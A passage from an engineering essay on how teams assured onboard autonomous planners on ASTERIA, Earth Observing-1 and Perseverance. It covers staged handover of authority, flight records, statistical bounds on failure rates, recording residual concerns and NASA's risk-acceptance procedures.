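Spacecraft are difficult to model because they combine things that formal tools handle poorly, such as the geometry of pointing, continuously changing battery charge and clocks of different precision. Remote Agent's lock table suited SPIN well because a lock is either held or free, but the radio's temperature would be harder to model. Chien notes that practical problems are limited in size, so engineers can do without the most general forms of logic.

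Whether a complete search is tractable depends on the number of states. Faster computers help, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the software. When a complete search would take too long, engineers can still run a partial one. It may cover far more cases than ordinary testing, but like testing, it can reveal errors without showing that none remain.

The other three obstacles create the need for expertise, because someone has to decide what to model and what to leave out. Chien says that world-class specialists did the Curiosity analysis. Few teams adding a planner to a CubeSat could call on such people.

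Better tools can reduce some of this work. Java PathFinder removed the need to translate Java by hand, and the Ames group's later tool made simplification safer, although its users still had to choose which details to replace. AI that writes models and machine-checked proofs could reduce the need for specialists and the work of writing specifications. Engineers would still have to judge whether the proved property was the one the spacecraft needed. For example, the imaginary satellite's radio could reach 61 °C even if engineers had proved that no transmission lasts longer than ten minutes.

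## Handing over command in stages, and the flight record

Engineers have less to prove about a planner if they let it decide very little on its first flight. They can then widen its authority in steps, using the results of each step as evidence for the next. The teams behind ASTERIA, Earth Observing-1 and Perseverance all worked this way, and at each step they had to judge how much of their earlier evidence still applied.

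### How a limit shrinks the claim

Suppose the imaginary satellite has five tasks. The number of plans its engineers have to consider depends on what the planner may decide:

| The planner may | Possible plans |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1 |
| Drop tasks but not reorder them | 2⁵ = 32 |
| Reorder tasks but not drop them | 5! = 120 |
| Drop and reorder tasks | 1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 326 |

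Letting the planner choose start times would add many more possibilities. If the planner isn't allowed to change anything, the engineers only need to show that one order is safe, and operators may already have run that sequence many times.

Suppose two of the five tasks are ten-minute transmissions, and the fixed order puts the other three between them, so the radio always has time to cool. The satellite could fly like this for years without the radio passing 52 °C. Once the planner is allowed to choose the order, 48 of the 120 possible orders put the two transmissions next to each other, and the radio can reach 61 °C. The years of flying the fixed order are no evidence of how hot the radio gets in those 48 orders.

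A limit on the planner's authority also adds a claim to the assurance case, because the engineers have to show that the limit holds. The counter on ASTERIA kept the tasks in order but could not stop them from overlapping, so the team needed a second constraint to make the limit hold.

### ASTERIA's first experiment

Troesch and colleagues set out to show that MEXEC could work with ASTERIA's existing flight software and was mature enough for operations. The same text could produce either an ordinary sequence or a MEXEC task network. MEXEC passed if the tasks ran in order and none started before its scheduled time. Every task network the team sent up between 4 and 20 September 2019 passed, apart from occasional one-second delays.

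One could object that this flight barely tested a planner. MEXEC lets engineers plug in different scheduling algorithms, and the team wrote a deliberately simple one for it that placed tasks one after another.

The team was testing whether MEXEC could take over commanding, where most of the new risks lay, although the objection is right about planning. Preparing for the flight exposed the early replies and the imprecise clock. If the team had started with a more ambitious experiment that also tested replanning, it would have met the same two problems and had more trouble telling one cause from another. Troesch and colleagues say that these timing problems shaped many of their later designs.

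The simple algorithm's success in flight is little evidence of how any other algorithm that engineers might plug in would perform. Because the task networks all ran to the end, the flight also provided little evidence about the stop command, which the team's safety argument depended on.

### ASTERIA's second experiment

For the momentum experiment, the team used ordinary ground tools to schedule three observations of the star 55 Cancri, then turned that schedule into a task network. Tasks no longer had to follow a fixed order, but each had constraints based on what it needed. The observations, for example, could run only while the momentum monitor was running. This required a new scheduling algorithm.

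The monitor used two limits. Crossing the upper one triggered the momentum dump, and the planner could not schedule a new monitor until momentum fell below the lower one. If there were a single limit of, say, 10 units, momentum hovering around 10 could stop and restart the observations every few minutes. Adding a lower limit of 6 prevents this, because observations resume only after momentum falls below 6.

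In the first experiment, the fault response stopped MEXEC at any irregularity. In this design, a failed monitor task was the signal for MEXEC to act, so the old response would have shut the software down just when the satellite needed it. The team changed the response, and now had to show that MEXEC recovers correctly when a task fails, rather than only that it stops when something goes wrong.

The team never tested that claim in orbit, because it lost contact with the satellite about three months before the mission's expected end. On the ground testbed, a simulator supplied the sensor readings, and MEXEC recovered all four times that momentum crossed the upper limit. Four successes in a single run are weak evidence of reliability, since a method that worked only 47% of the time would still succeed four times in a row about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

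They are better evidence that the planner and the executive followed the logic of the task network than that a dump in orbit would have lowered the momentum before fault protection activated. The latter is a physical question, and the team had chosen the limits to suit the simulator. Troesch and colleagues expected the method to help most as the satellite sank toward the atmosphere and the ground predictions became less reliable, but limits chosen for a simulator would also be hardest to trust in those conditions.

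### Earth Observing-1's steps to routine use

The Earth Observing-1 team took about 14 months to go from a first onboard test to routine use. Cichy and colleagues list the steps. The last column is an interpretation of what each step added.

| Date | Step | New element |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Cloud detection aboard the satellite | Image analysis |
| May 2003 | Check of the path from the autonomy software to the flight software | Ability to send commands |
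| July 2003 | Satellite runs commands that CASPER generated on the ground | CASPER's model, with time for people to inspect its output |
| August 2003 | Upload of the full software | Running everything on the satellite's own processor |
| October 2003 | Calibration image and downlink | Onboard planning of a simple job |
| January 2004 | Science observation | Onboard planning of a complete observation |
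| April 2004 | Image analysis leads to another observation | Goals that no person had requested |
| From May 2004 | Wider automation of science operations | Everyday use |

The team also let the planner, CASPER, command the satellite only during periods they had cleared in advance. The models grew gradually too, from calibrations to observations, downlinks and pointing.

An anomaly on 1 April 2004 shows the benefit of small steps. Tran and colleagues were testing a single scenario in which the satellite would photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, classify the image into snow, water, ice and land, and check it for cloud. It would then request more images if the result was interesting enough. A bug in the flight software's time code stopped the analysis from running. Operators saw warnings at the next ground contact and traced the cause using log files and replayed telemetry. The team lost one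 analysis and ran the full cycle successfully later that month.

Other faults became apparent only after routine use had begun. The incorrect transceiver rule blocked a downlink in July 2004, and CASPER deleted a ground contact in January 2005 after operators had switched on the transceiver themselves. The steps in the table expanded what the software could do, but they did not specifically test what would happen when people changed the satellite's state without going through the planner.

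The fourth anomaly that Tran and colleagues describe occurred on 26 February 2005, during an ordinary observation of Peru. SCL, the executive, sent a command to close the cover of the Advanced Land Imager. The cover closed, but a surge in processor load kept SCL from registering the change, so it treated the command as failed and sent it again. SCL had the highest priority of the autonomy programs but ranked below all the flight software's tasks. The team had not found the cause of the surge when it published its account.

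The retry was harmless because closing a closed cover changes nothing. A retry of "turn 30° to the left" would have pointed the satellite in the wrong direction. Before letting an executive repeat commands on its own, a team should check which ones are safe to send twice.

None of the four anomalies endangered the satellite, which supports the claim that the safeguards and the gradual rollout limited the harm from mistakes. The anomalies are weaker evidence about the software's later reliability, because the team changed the models after several of them. The satellite was therefore run by a series of slightly different planners over more than 12 years of operation.

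In autumn 2004, the team began flying Livingstone 2, a fault-diagnosis program with even less authority, since it could detect faults but not respond to them. It was not running during any of the four anomalies. Its model covered the spacecraft but not CASPER or SCL, so it would not have detected errors inside those programs.

### Perseverance's trials and rehearsals

Perseverance's team had to introduce the rover's planner in the middle of a busy mission. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes the approach as "crawl, walk, run".

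The team began with the rover's twin on Earth. In July 2022 it rehearsed a cycle of planning and execution that concentrated on cameras and other remote instruments. A fuller rehearsal in November included the first drive with the planner in control. Three short trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023:

- In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities that moved no machinery. It started activities early and late, aborted ones that ran too long, and handed back control.
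- The second added communication windows, sleeping, waking and heating, again with dummy activities.
- In the third, the planner ran real science and engineering activities for an entire sol.

Waldram explains that most of the earlier verification had used software simulations, and that the trials were meant to show that those results applied to the real rover. Three trials could not cover the range of situations in the 182 test cases, but they could reveal a large difference between the simulations and the rover, which the team needed to rule out before relying on the simulations. The second trial sensibly used dummy activities, so that a heating error could not damage a moving arm.

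From 2 to 14 August 2023, the operations team held a readiness test. Operators planned two sols with the usual staff, tools and deadlines, ran the first plan on the twin rover, and used the data it returned to prepare the second. They had to do this on their days off because the real rover still needed plans. They fully met every objective except keeping the heating going during the handover from one plan to the next, which they met only in part.

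### Training the operators

More than 150 people attended "flight school", which had seven sessions and over ten hours of material. From April to September 2023, the team also held tabletop exercises in which operators practiced writing constraints and switching between the planner and sequences. For about the first six months of regular use, a specialist called the Onboard Planner (OBP) Chair sat with the operators to check plans and explain what the rover had done.

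Training belongs in the assurance case because the planner's safety depends partly on what operators expect of it. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, warn that people may expect the planner to save energy cleverly, although it usually starts an activity as early as its constraints allow. An operator who gives an activity a window from 8:00 to 14:00 and assumes the rover will wait for a warmer hour may get an 8:00 start and a long preheat that uses more energy. The team taught operators to expect early starts and built a ground tool that narrows the windows to save energy.

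### Two releases

The planner took over regular operations on 5 October 2023 with its first release, the "walk" stage. Activities could start early or late and run longer or shorter, but their order stayed fixed. In the second release, the planner could also reorder activities within the operators' constraints, start drives sooner and add optional activities when energy and time allowed. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the last features the operations team wanted came into use in May 2024.

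In the five-task example, the first release would have allowed only one task order, with flexible times, and the second would have allowed many. The first release saved a good deal of energy, but its rules left much of the planner's ability unused. Once operators trusted the planner, lifting those rules became the team's highest priority apart from urgent repairs.

One part of the rollout was less cautious. The rover collected its first rock sample under the planner about a week after regular use began, although some people had said the planner would never handle sampling because the task was too complex and risky.

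Some features of the planner are permanently switched off, including one that lengthens activities to fill spare time. Waldram says their benefit did not justify the work of testing them and preparing the operations team. The assurance case can therefore leave these features out of its claim, as long as it includes evidence that nobody can switch them on by accident.

### The option to go back

The team kept the ability to return to sequences and listed conditions that might make it do so. Most of the criteria that Hazelrig and colleagues list concern the people on the ground. A ten-hour planning shift was acceptable on the first day, but several single-sol plans in a row that each took 8 to 8.5 hours would lead to a review. So would too many workarounds, or a gap in the software that checked commands before they were sent. The criterion for the rover itself was informal. "If thermal even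 so much as looks at us weirdly," the team would probably return to sequences.

Being able to return to the previous method makes a first release easier to justify, because a mistake need not last beyond the next plan. But Waldram points out that supporting both methods indefinitely would mean keeping the ground software compatible with each and training people in both, and would create more chances for command errors. Before the rollout, a working group therefore checked every kind of operation the rover performed for any that the planner could not handle.

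The option of going back to sequences has probably become less valuable over time. Hazelrig and colleagues say that some plans now stay within the rover's power limits only because of the planner. The team would have to cut those plans if it went back. Operators still get some practice with sequences, since they use them for flight software updates, for recovery from safe mode, and during solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact.

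### The record so far

The planner's totals have grown steadily. Waldram gives figures for January 2025 and Chien for September 2025. Chien's October 2026 talk, *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives the latest figures, for December 2025.

| | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
| Planner runs | 6,917 | 10,688 | Not given |
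| Activities | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Rock cores | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

The planner's plans covered about 93% of the roughly 702 sols between its first day and 25 September 2025. Chien reports that no anomaly forced a return to sequences in that time.

The record also includes evidence that the planner is useful. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully and that they added about 7.7% to the rover's other activities. Operators would have left these observations out of a plan based on their own cautious energy forecasts.

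MEXEC has no comparable record. Its own planner and executive have flown only on ASTERIA, though Perseverance's record supports the timeline library that the two planners share. JPL lists several prototypes that use MEXEC, along with CADRE, a team of small rovers bound for the Moon. CADRE will be a harder test than ASTERIA because one robot plans for the whole group and that role can pass to another. It had not flown by November 2026, when the company building its lander was aiming for March or April 2027, according to Zacks' *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* (2026).

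### What zero returns in 384 plans can prove

Suppose each plan has the same chance *p* of forcing a return to sequences, and no plan affects another. The chance of 384 plans without a return is (1 − *p*)³⁸⁴. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/384) ≈ 0.0078

The bound is therefore about 0.8%, or one plan in 129. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of plans gives almost the same answer.

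A run of 384 plans without a forced return is still consistent with a true rate of 0.8%, and at that rate the next 384 plans would have a 95% chance of including at least one. To bring the upper bound on that rate down to one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 plans without a forced return. That would take more than 150 years at the pace of the first two years, roughly 195 plans a year.

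Counting planner runs instead of plans does not tighten the bound per plan. Zero returns in 10,688 runs gives a bound of 0.028% per run, but each plan involves about 28 runs, so the bound per plan is still about 0.8%.

### Plans that share their conditions

The plans are not independent, because consecutive plans use the same software and heating tables, in the same season, with the same aging battery. A fault that appears only in certain conditions would tend to affect many plans in a row or none.

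If plans succeeded or failed together in groups of ten, for example, 384 plans would count as about 38 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 7.6%. Nobody knows the right group size, and it would differ from fault to fault. An error that depends on the chance timing of two programs might affect any plan, so the simple calculation is more accurate for that kind of fault.

### Plans that differ from future ones

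The calculation also holds only if future plans resemble past ones. Remote Agent's deadlock had never appeared in thousands of runs on the ground. Even 2,000 clean runs would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the chance of failure per run, yet the deadlock occurred on the first day in flight, when the software ran under different conditions.

Perseverance's plans have already changed since the earliest ones, which used the first release and its fixed order of activities. Many plans were made after the last features came into use, but this is certain only for the 127 added between the January and September 2025 totals. Those 127 alone give a bound of about 2.3%.

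The rover's surroundings and software have changed as well. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe its climb over steep, fractured slopes to the rim of Jezero Crater and beyond between September 2024 and December 2025. The team allowed the rover to tilt and slip more than before and updated its flight software. Generative AI planned the routes for two drives in December 2025, and the planner may also have to schedule more drives like them.

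Power will probably matter most. The rover's nuclear power source produces less each year, and its battery loses capacity. Waldram told the science team that the energy the planner saves would therefore become more important. Later plans will depend more on the planner, with less energy to spare if it makes a mistake.

The record also covers only the kinds of plans that operators choose to send. Hazelrig and colleagues expected to simulate many possible versions of each sol, but they now simulate the most likely one because their own habits rule out most of the others. The rover uses most of its cameras in daylight, several instruments share a mast or an arm and cannot all work at once, and operators don't schedule blind drives at midnight. Operators also add a dummy activity to some plans so that the rover wakes and starts heating earlier, which protects the next activity from a delay. The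 384 plans are good evidence about the planner together with these precautions, but much weaker evidence about what it would do with a plan that broke the usual habits.

### Anomalies that did not force a return

Mars 2020 staff filed 159 anomaly reports between October 2023 and early 2025. Waldram counts 25 that involved the new way of operating, about one for every ten plans. He defined that category broadly, and many of the 25 were lessons about unfamiliar behavior. Engineers caught far more of the problems on the ground than on Mars.

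Six of the reports concerned failed activities, a rate of 2.3% across 257 plans and three times the upper bound on forced returns. Waldram assigns one and a half of the six to the planner's software, three and a half to the heating data it relied on, and one to a ground tool. The halves suggest that one anomaly had two causes. Operators prepared the heating data with new scripts and had to review it by hand, which made mistakes possible. Gaines, by contrast, counts five anomalies in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software, so the number of "planner failures" depends heavily on who classifies the anomalies.

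A forced return also depends on a human decision. Before the rollout, the team expected that it would probably go back to sequences if the heating behaved even slightly oddly. Several heating problems followed, but the team stayed with the planner. That may have been the right choice, since the problems were manageable and the planner was saving a great deal of energy. But the absence of forced returns partly reflects how much trouble the team was willing to accept. Hazelrig and colleagues acknowledge that operators tolerate the planner's unfamiliar failures only because its benefits are so large.

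The definition also excludes some returns. Chien makes an exception for solar conjunction, and Waldram adds flight software updates. Hazelrig and colleagues limit their claim to normal planning, because the rover needs sequences to recover from safe mode. If a planner error put the rover in safe mode, operators would have to use sequences for a while, and someone would have to decide whether that counted as a return.

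Measurements of margin would be more informative than a count of forced returns. For example, operators do not let drives take the battery below 40% charge. If the battery's lowest charge on each sol had stayed above 55% for two years, that would be reassuring. If it had drifted from 55% down to 42%, there would still be no forced returns, but the team would know it had a problem.

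## Recording and accepting the concerns that remain

Perseverance's team knew about several heating problems and left the planner in command anyway. Every team that flies a planner accepts some remaining hazards, doubts and untested conditions, called residual concerns. Engineers have to record these clearly enough that whoever accepts them knows what could go wrong, and that a later team can tell when the acceptance no longer applies.

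Residual concerns can lead to accidents in different ways. Engineers may make a mistake in building a safeguard that requires unusual care. Someone may switch on a feature whose hazards engineers set aside because it was off. Operators may break a flight rule that was adopted instead of repairing a defect. There are also always hazards that engineers have not identified.

### A safeguard that is easy to get wrong

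Smith and colleagues do not say which safeguard on ASTERIA needed particular care. A concern like this is easy to lose track of because a hazard table can list a safeguard against every hazard before anyone has written the code.

For example, engineers on the imaginary satellite might add a timer that turns the radio off after ten minutes. If the processor reset eight minutes into a transmission and the radio stayed on, the timer would start again from zero and the transmission would last 18 minutes. At the heating and cooling rates used earlier, a radio that started at 35 °C would reach about 60.6 °C, just over its limit. The entry for this safeguard should describe that mistake, not just list a "ten-minute timer", so that the next programmer doesn't have to rediscover the problem. It should also include a test that resets the processor in mid-transmission.

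### A hazard that needs an unused feature

Some of the hazards on ASTERIA depended on MEXEC features that the first flight did not use, so Smith and colleagues stayed involved with the developers so that later experiments would benefit from the analysis. That works as long as the same people are available. But JPL has since used MEXEC in prototypes for other missions, and an engineer who switches on a feature there may never have seen ASTERIA's hazard table. A warning in the feature's documentation is more likely to reach that engineer.

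The entry also has to record whether an "unused" feature was deleted, disabled with a setting, or simply avoided by operators. Deleted code cannot run, but a disabled feature can come back after one wrong command or a reset that restores the default settings. If operators avoid a feature only out of habit, new operators may still use it. If a setting keeps the feature off, the evidence should include a test of that setting after a reset and a list of the people who can change it.

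### A defect handled by a flight rule

Parjan and Gaines do not say how many of the 57 anomalies in Perseverance's test campaign led to a flight rule or other workaround instead of a repair. Engineers described the key problems and recorded the evidence for closing them in the mission's formal problem reports, and kept their working notes on them in separate tickets.

A flight rule can be the safer choice. A repair can introduce new errors, so it calls for regression testing, whereas a flight rule leaves the tested software as it is. The defect also stays aboard, though, and safety now depends on people following the rule in every plan. If operators and their tools miss a given rule in one plan in 1,000, and the team sends 195 plans a year, the chance of at least one breach in a year is:

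1 − 0.999¹⁹⁵ ≈ 18%

With ten such rules, it rises to about 86%. Most breaches would do no harm, because the defect also needs the right conditions to occur, but each workaround adds to the risk.

Flight rules are also harder to apply to a planner. For example, a rule might require at least 20 minutes between two transmissions. Ground software can check a sequence against this rule before sending it, because the sequence contains exact times. A plan for an onboard planner does not contain exact times, and a rule that exists only in the operators' handbook does not constrain the schedule the planner makes. Operators therefore have to write the rule into the plan as a constraint, or show that no schedule the plan allows could break it. The entry should state which they did.

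### Hazards that nobody has identified

Engineers cannot record a hazard they have not thought of, but they can roughly estimate how many errors remain in the code. Chien cites error rates for the Space Shuttle and leading software companies, as well as two surveys that found much higher rates. The last column shows how many errors each rate implies for the planner's roughly 56,000 lines.

| Software | Remaining defects per 1,000 lines | Equivalent for Perseverance's planner |
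|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle avionics | 0.1 | About 6 |
| Leading software companies | 0.2 | About 11 |
| A broader reliability survey | 1.4 | About 78 |
| A survey of military systems | 5 to 55 | 280 to 3,080 |

Given how carefully JPL tested and reviewed the planner, 6 to 11 defects is a more reasonable guess than several hundred. It is still only a rough guide, because the rates come from other kinds of software written by other organizations, and people count defects differently. Lines of code are also a poor measure of difficulty, since a few hundred lines that manage heating may contain more errors than thousands that format reports. The line count dates from 2022, before the planner's second release.

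The flight record does not establish the number of defects either. The five anomalies involving the planner's software in its first year of regular use would be compatible with 6 defects or with 78, because operations reveal only the defects that the rover's plans happen to trigger.

Most of these defects may pose no danger to the rover. A defect can harm it only if the faulty code is used by a real plan, takes effect at a bad moment, and causes a harmful command or prevents a necessary one, and if the other safeguards then fail to stop the damage. Even a wrong word in a warning message might count as a defect. Still, if each defect had an independent 2% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous defect would be about 20% with 11 defects and 79% with 78. The 2% is invented for illustration, as nobody has measured the real figure.

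Counting defects also misses hazards that involve no coding error. ASTERIA's flight software, for instance, returned "complete" when its programmers intended. A planner with no defects could still have dangerous interactions that nobody had found.

A team can record why it expects to have missed something. NASA's *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) lists novelty, complexity, cost constraints and schedule pressure as possible sources of unknown or underappreciated risk. A first planner on an old spacecraft is at least novel. The team could also record any conditions that no testbed reproduced and any part of the flight software whose developers were unavailable. The most useful protection against an unidentified hazard is one that works whatever the cause, such as fault protection or spare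 battery charge.

### A sample entry

The entry below is an illustration for the imaginary satellite. It does not come from any mission's records.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The planner starts a ten-minute transmission while the radio is still warm from the last one |
| Consequence | The radio can reach 61 °C, above its 60 °C limit, and the satellite could lose its only transmitter |
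| Control | Every transmission task requires the radio to be below 40 °C at the start; ground software rejects a task network in which that constraint is missing |
| Evidence | Calculated peak of 55 °C; a chamber test that starts at 40 °C; testbed runs with late and missing temperature readings |
| Still open | Nobody has tested the control in orbit |
| Owner | The thermal engineer for the radio, by name |
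| Reopen if | Transmissions can last longer than ten minutes, the panel can exceed 35 °C, or software changes how often the planner receives the temperature |

The owner needs to know enough about the radio to recognize when a change matters, but need not be the person who accepts the risk. A thermal engineer, for example, can keep the entry accurate without having the authority to put the satellite at risk.

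The "reopen if" field matters most once the original team has left. Suppose operators later want 15-minute transmissions. The planner still waits until the radio is below 40 °C, so the control works as written. But a radio that starts at 40 °C on a 35 °C panel now peaks at about 60.1 °C. Someone who checked only that the constraint was in place would approve the change.

### Reopening part of the case

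After a change, engineers have to find the claims that depended on what changed. NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, a page in its software engineering handbook, gives the example of a spacecraft that must unfold its solar array after the rocket's protective nose fairing comes off, but not before. Analysts list every command that could remove a barrier to unfolding the array, and every stored sequence that sends one of those commands. When two new hazardous commands appear late in development, the analysts add them to the list and confirm that no new stored sequence uses them. Once testing is complete, they cite the tests in which the array's motors stayed unpowered, and the rest of the analysis still holds.

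Searching stored sequences would not be enough with a planner aboard, because the planner could put a new command into a schedule that no person had written. The analysts would also need to find every task that can send the command and check the constraints on each one.

ASTERIA's second experiment needed much more rework because it allowed tasks to run in a flexible order, used a new scheduling algorithm and changed the response to failed tasks. The following table is an interpretation of how these changes affected the original claim tree.

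| Claim | Why the change affects it | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| MEXEC does not corrupt spacecraft software or data | MEXEC has new scheduling code | Repeat the code analysis and memory checks |
| MEXEC's own execution is safe | A failed task no longer stops MEXEC | Show that MEXEC recovers correctly |
| The team has identified all plausible interaction hazards | Tasks can run in orders that the first flight ruled out | Return to the hazards set aside earlier and search for others |
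| The interactions are safe from every hazard the team has identified | Some safeguards may have relied on the fixed order | Find those safeguards and replace them |

All four claims need some new work, but much of the old evidence still applies. Under the guidance from Dezfuli and colleagues, earlier parts of a case remain valid until new conditions invalidate them. The team must then revise those parts so that the whole case is sound again.

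Other changes, such as the aging of Perseverance's battery, happen without anyone deciding to make them. Dezfuli and colleagues want teams to define the limits within which they understand the risk, including hardware condition and operator training. Noticing when a spacecraft drifts outside those limits is difficult. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking the assurance case to the system that operators already use to monitor the spacecraft. For instance, if a claim depended on the battery staying above 40% charge, a reading of 45% could prompt someone to review the claim before it became false.

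### Who accepts the risk

NASA's current procedure for accepting risk is NPR 8000.4C, which NASA lists as expiring on 19 April 2027. The manager responsible for the program or project accepts the risk, but Technical Authorities, specialists outside the project's chain of command, have to agree that the technical case is sound and the risk acceptable. If they disagree, the decision moves up a level. Deep Space 1's managers made a decision of this kind in 1999, when they let Remote Agent run again with a known deadlock but refused the patch for it.

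NASA staff and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory have proposed a framework that would give the assurance case a formal place in decisions about accepting risk. Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood (2022), in *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework*, argue that NASA needs clearer accountability for accepting risk and more flexibility for commercial providers. The 2025 guidance from Dezfuli and colleagues develops the framework. Its detailed requirements are a template for a future directive and are not yet binding, although NASA's existing safety policy already relies on the concept of an assurance case.

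In the guidance, the Acquirer is the NASA organization that orders the work, and the Provider is the team that does it. The Acquirer first states how much risk it will tolerate. The Provider then proposes how to stay within that limit, what evidence it will produce, and why that evidence will be enough. After the Technical Authorities give their view, one person at the Acquirer accepts the risk of going ahead with the plan. When the work is done, the Provider submits its assurance case for review, the Technical Authorities again agree or object, and one person at the Acquirer signs to let the project proceed. Everett and colleagues had wanted the Acquirer to go further and accept each success criterion individually.

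In both the current procedure and the proposal, a manager accepts the risk and independent specialists examine the technical argument. The larger difference is that, under the proposal, the manager signs a decision about an explicit limit on risk, supported by an argument that others can inspect. A single signature also makes responsibility hard to spread, since the manager cannot assume that another signer looked more closely.

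Dezfuli and colleagues advise Providers not to claim "adequate assurance" in their case, because only the Acquirer can decide that. MEXEC's developers, for example, could have argued that its interactions were safe from every hazard they had listed, but someone else would have decided whether that was enough to risk the satellite.

Agreeing on the evidence in advance is partly a defense against confirmation bias. Everett and colleagues point out that it stops a team from building an argument afterward to justify whatever results it got. It would not help a team notice a hazard that it left out of the plan. It can, however, expose an unrealistic demand early. One of the guidance's examples of a possible evidence requirement is at least 95% probability of 99.9% reliability. If engineers tried to meet that by counting independent trials without a failure, they would need:

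ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995 trials

Perseverance's team would need more than 15 years to send that many plans. A sensible Acquirer would ask for other evidence or set a different limit.

The limit can also vary with what is at stake. For high-priority objectives, the guidance recommends strict numerical limits. For low-priority ones, it requires only that the mission be as safe as reasonably practicable, which means making every safety improvement that is worth the effort. A MEXEC-style experiment on a CubeSat that has finished its main mission could reasonably fall in the low-priority group, so the same untested stop command might be acceptable there but not on Perseverance.

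### How ASTERIA's engineers received the method

Smith and colleagues judged their methods "somewhat" understandable to the software engineers. The engineers found it useful to break the argument into smaller pieces for discussion, and the hazard analysis gave them usable results. But they did not present their review as an assurance case.

Smith and colleagues put this down to reluctance to depart from JPL's established style of review. The autonomy experiment was already new to the CubeSat project, and presenting it as an assurance case, a format the reviewers were not used to, would have made the review harder. This explanation is plausible, and the engineers' choice was reasonable, since reviewers who are struggling with a notation have less attention for the hazards. But the explanation comes from the people who were promoting the method, and the engineers may simply have thought the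 usual format was good enough.

The favorable findings need similar caution. Smith and colleagues evaluated their own approach on one small project. No second team did the same job without an assurance case, and experienced engineers might have concentrated on the interactions anyway.

### What the form adds to requirements, tests and reviews

Perseverance's team does not appear to have published a structured assurance case for its planner. Parjan and Gaines instead describe requirements, tests, reviews and problem reports. The planner has operated for more than 700 sols on that basis, so a planner can fly successfully without a published case.

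Ordinary safety analysis can also catch some of the errors that an assurance case should expose. In another of NASA's handbook examples, a hazard report lists three wires as independent ways to detect when the fairing separates. Analysts carefully trace the wires using a wiring list, without a claim tree, and find that two of them depend on the same converter, so a single fault could disable both. Engineers then have to change the design or correct the report.

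An assurance case is more useful when the argument is spread across several documents. A table that matches requirements to tests, like Perseverance's, does not explain why meeting all the requirements would make the rover safe, or what has to stay true for the tests to remain relevant. For example, the decision to replay real plans instead of running large numbers of random tests assumed that later plans and conditions would be similar enough to those replayed. An assurance case would put this assumption next to the claim it supports, and the aging of the battery would be an obvious reason to reopen it. Without an assurance case, a new engineer would have to work out the connection from test reports and battery data.

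That advantage is greatest for a team that expects to widen a planner's authority, because the team will repeatedly have to work out which evidence still applies. For a single short experiment with fixed tasks, a good hazard table and the usual reviews may be enough. NASA has no standard answer yet on how much assurance a given degree of authority requires. *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a poster by Lin and Logsdon from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, examines how the required assurance changes with a system's autonomy and authority, and lists reusable guidance for teams among its next steps.

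A small team could get most of the benefit without asking reviewers to learn a notation. It could keep its usual review format and add one page of claims and assumptions in plain sentences, followed by entries like the one for the radio. Software could fill in some of this from the hazard table, as on ASTERIA, so there need not be much extra writing. Keeping the page current is harder after the review, when the team is busy operating the spacecraft and nobody is asking to see it.
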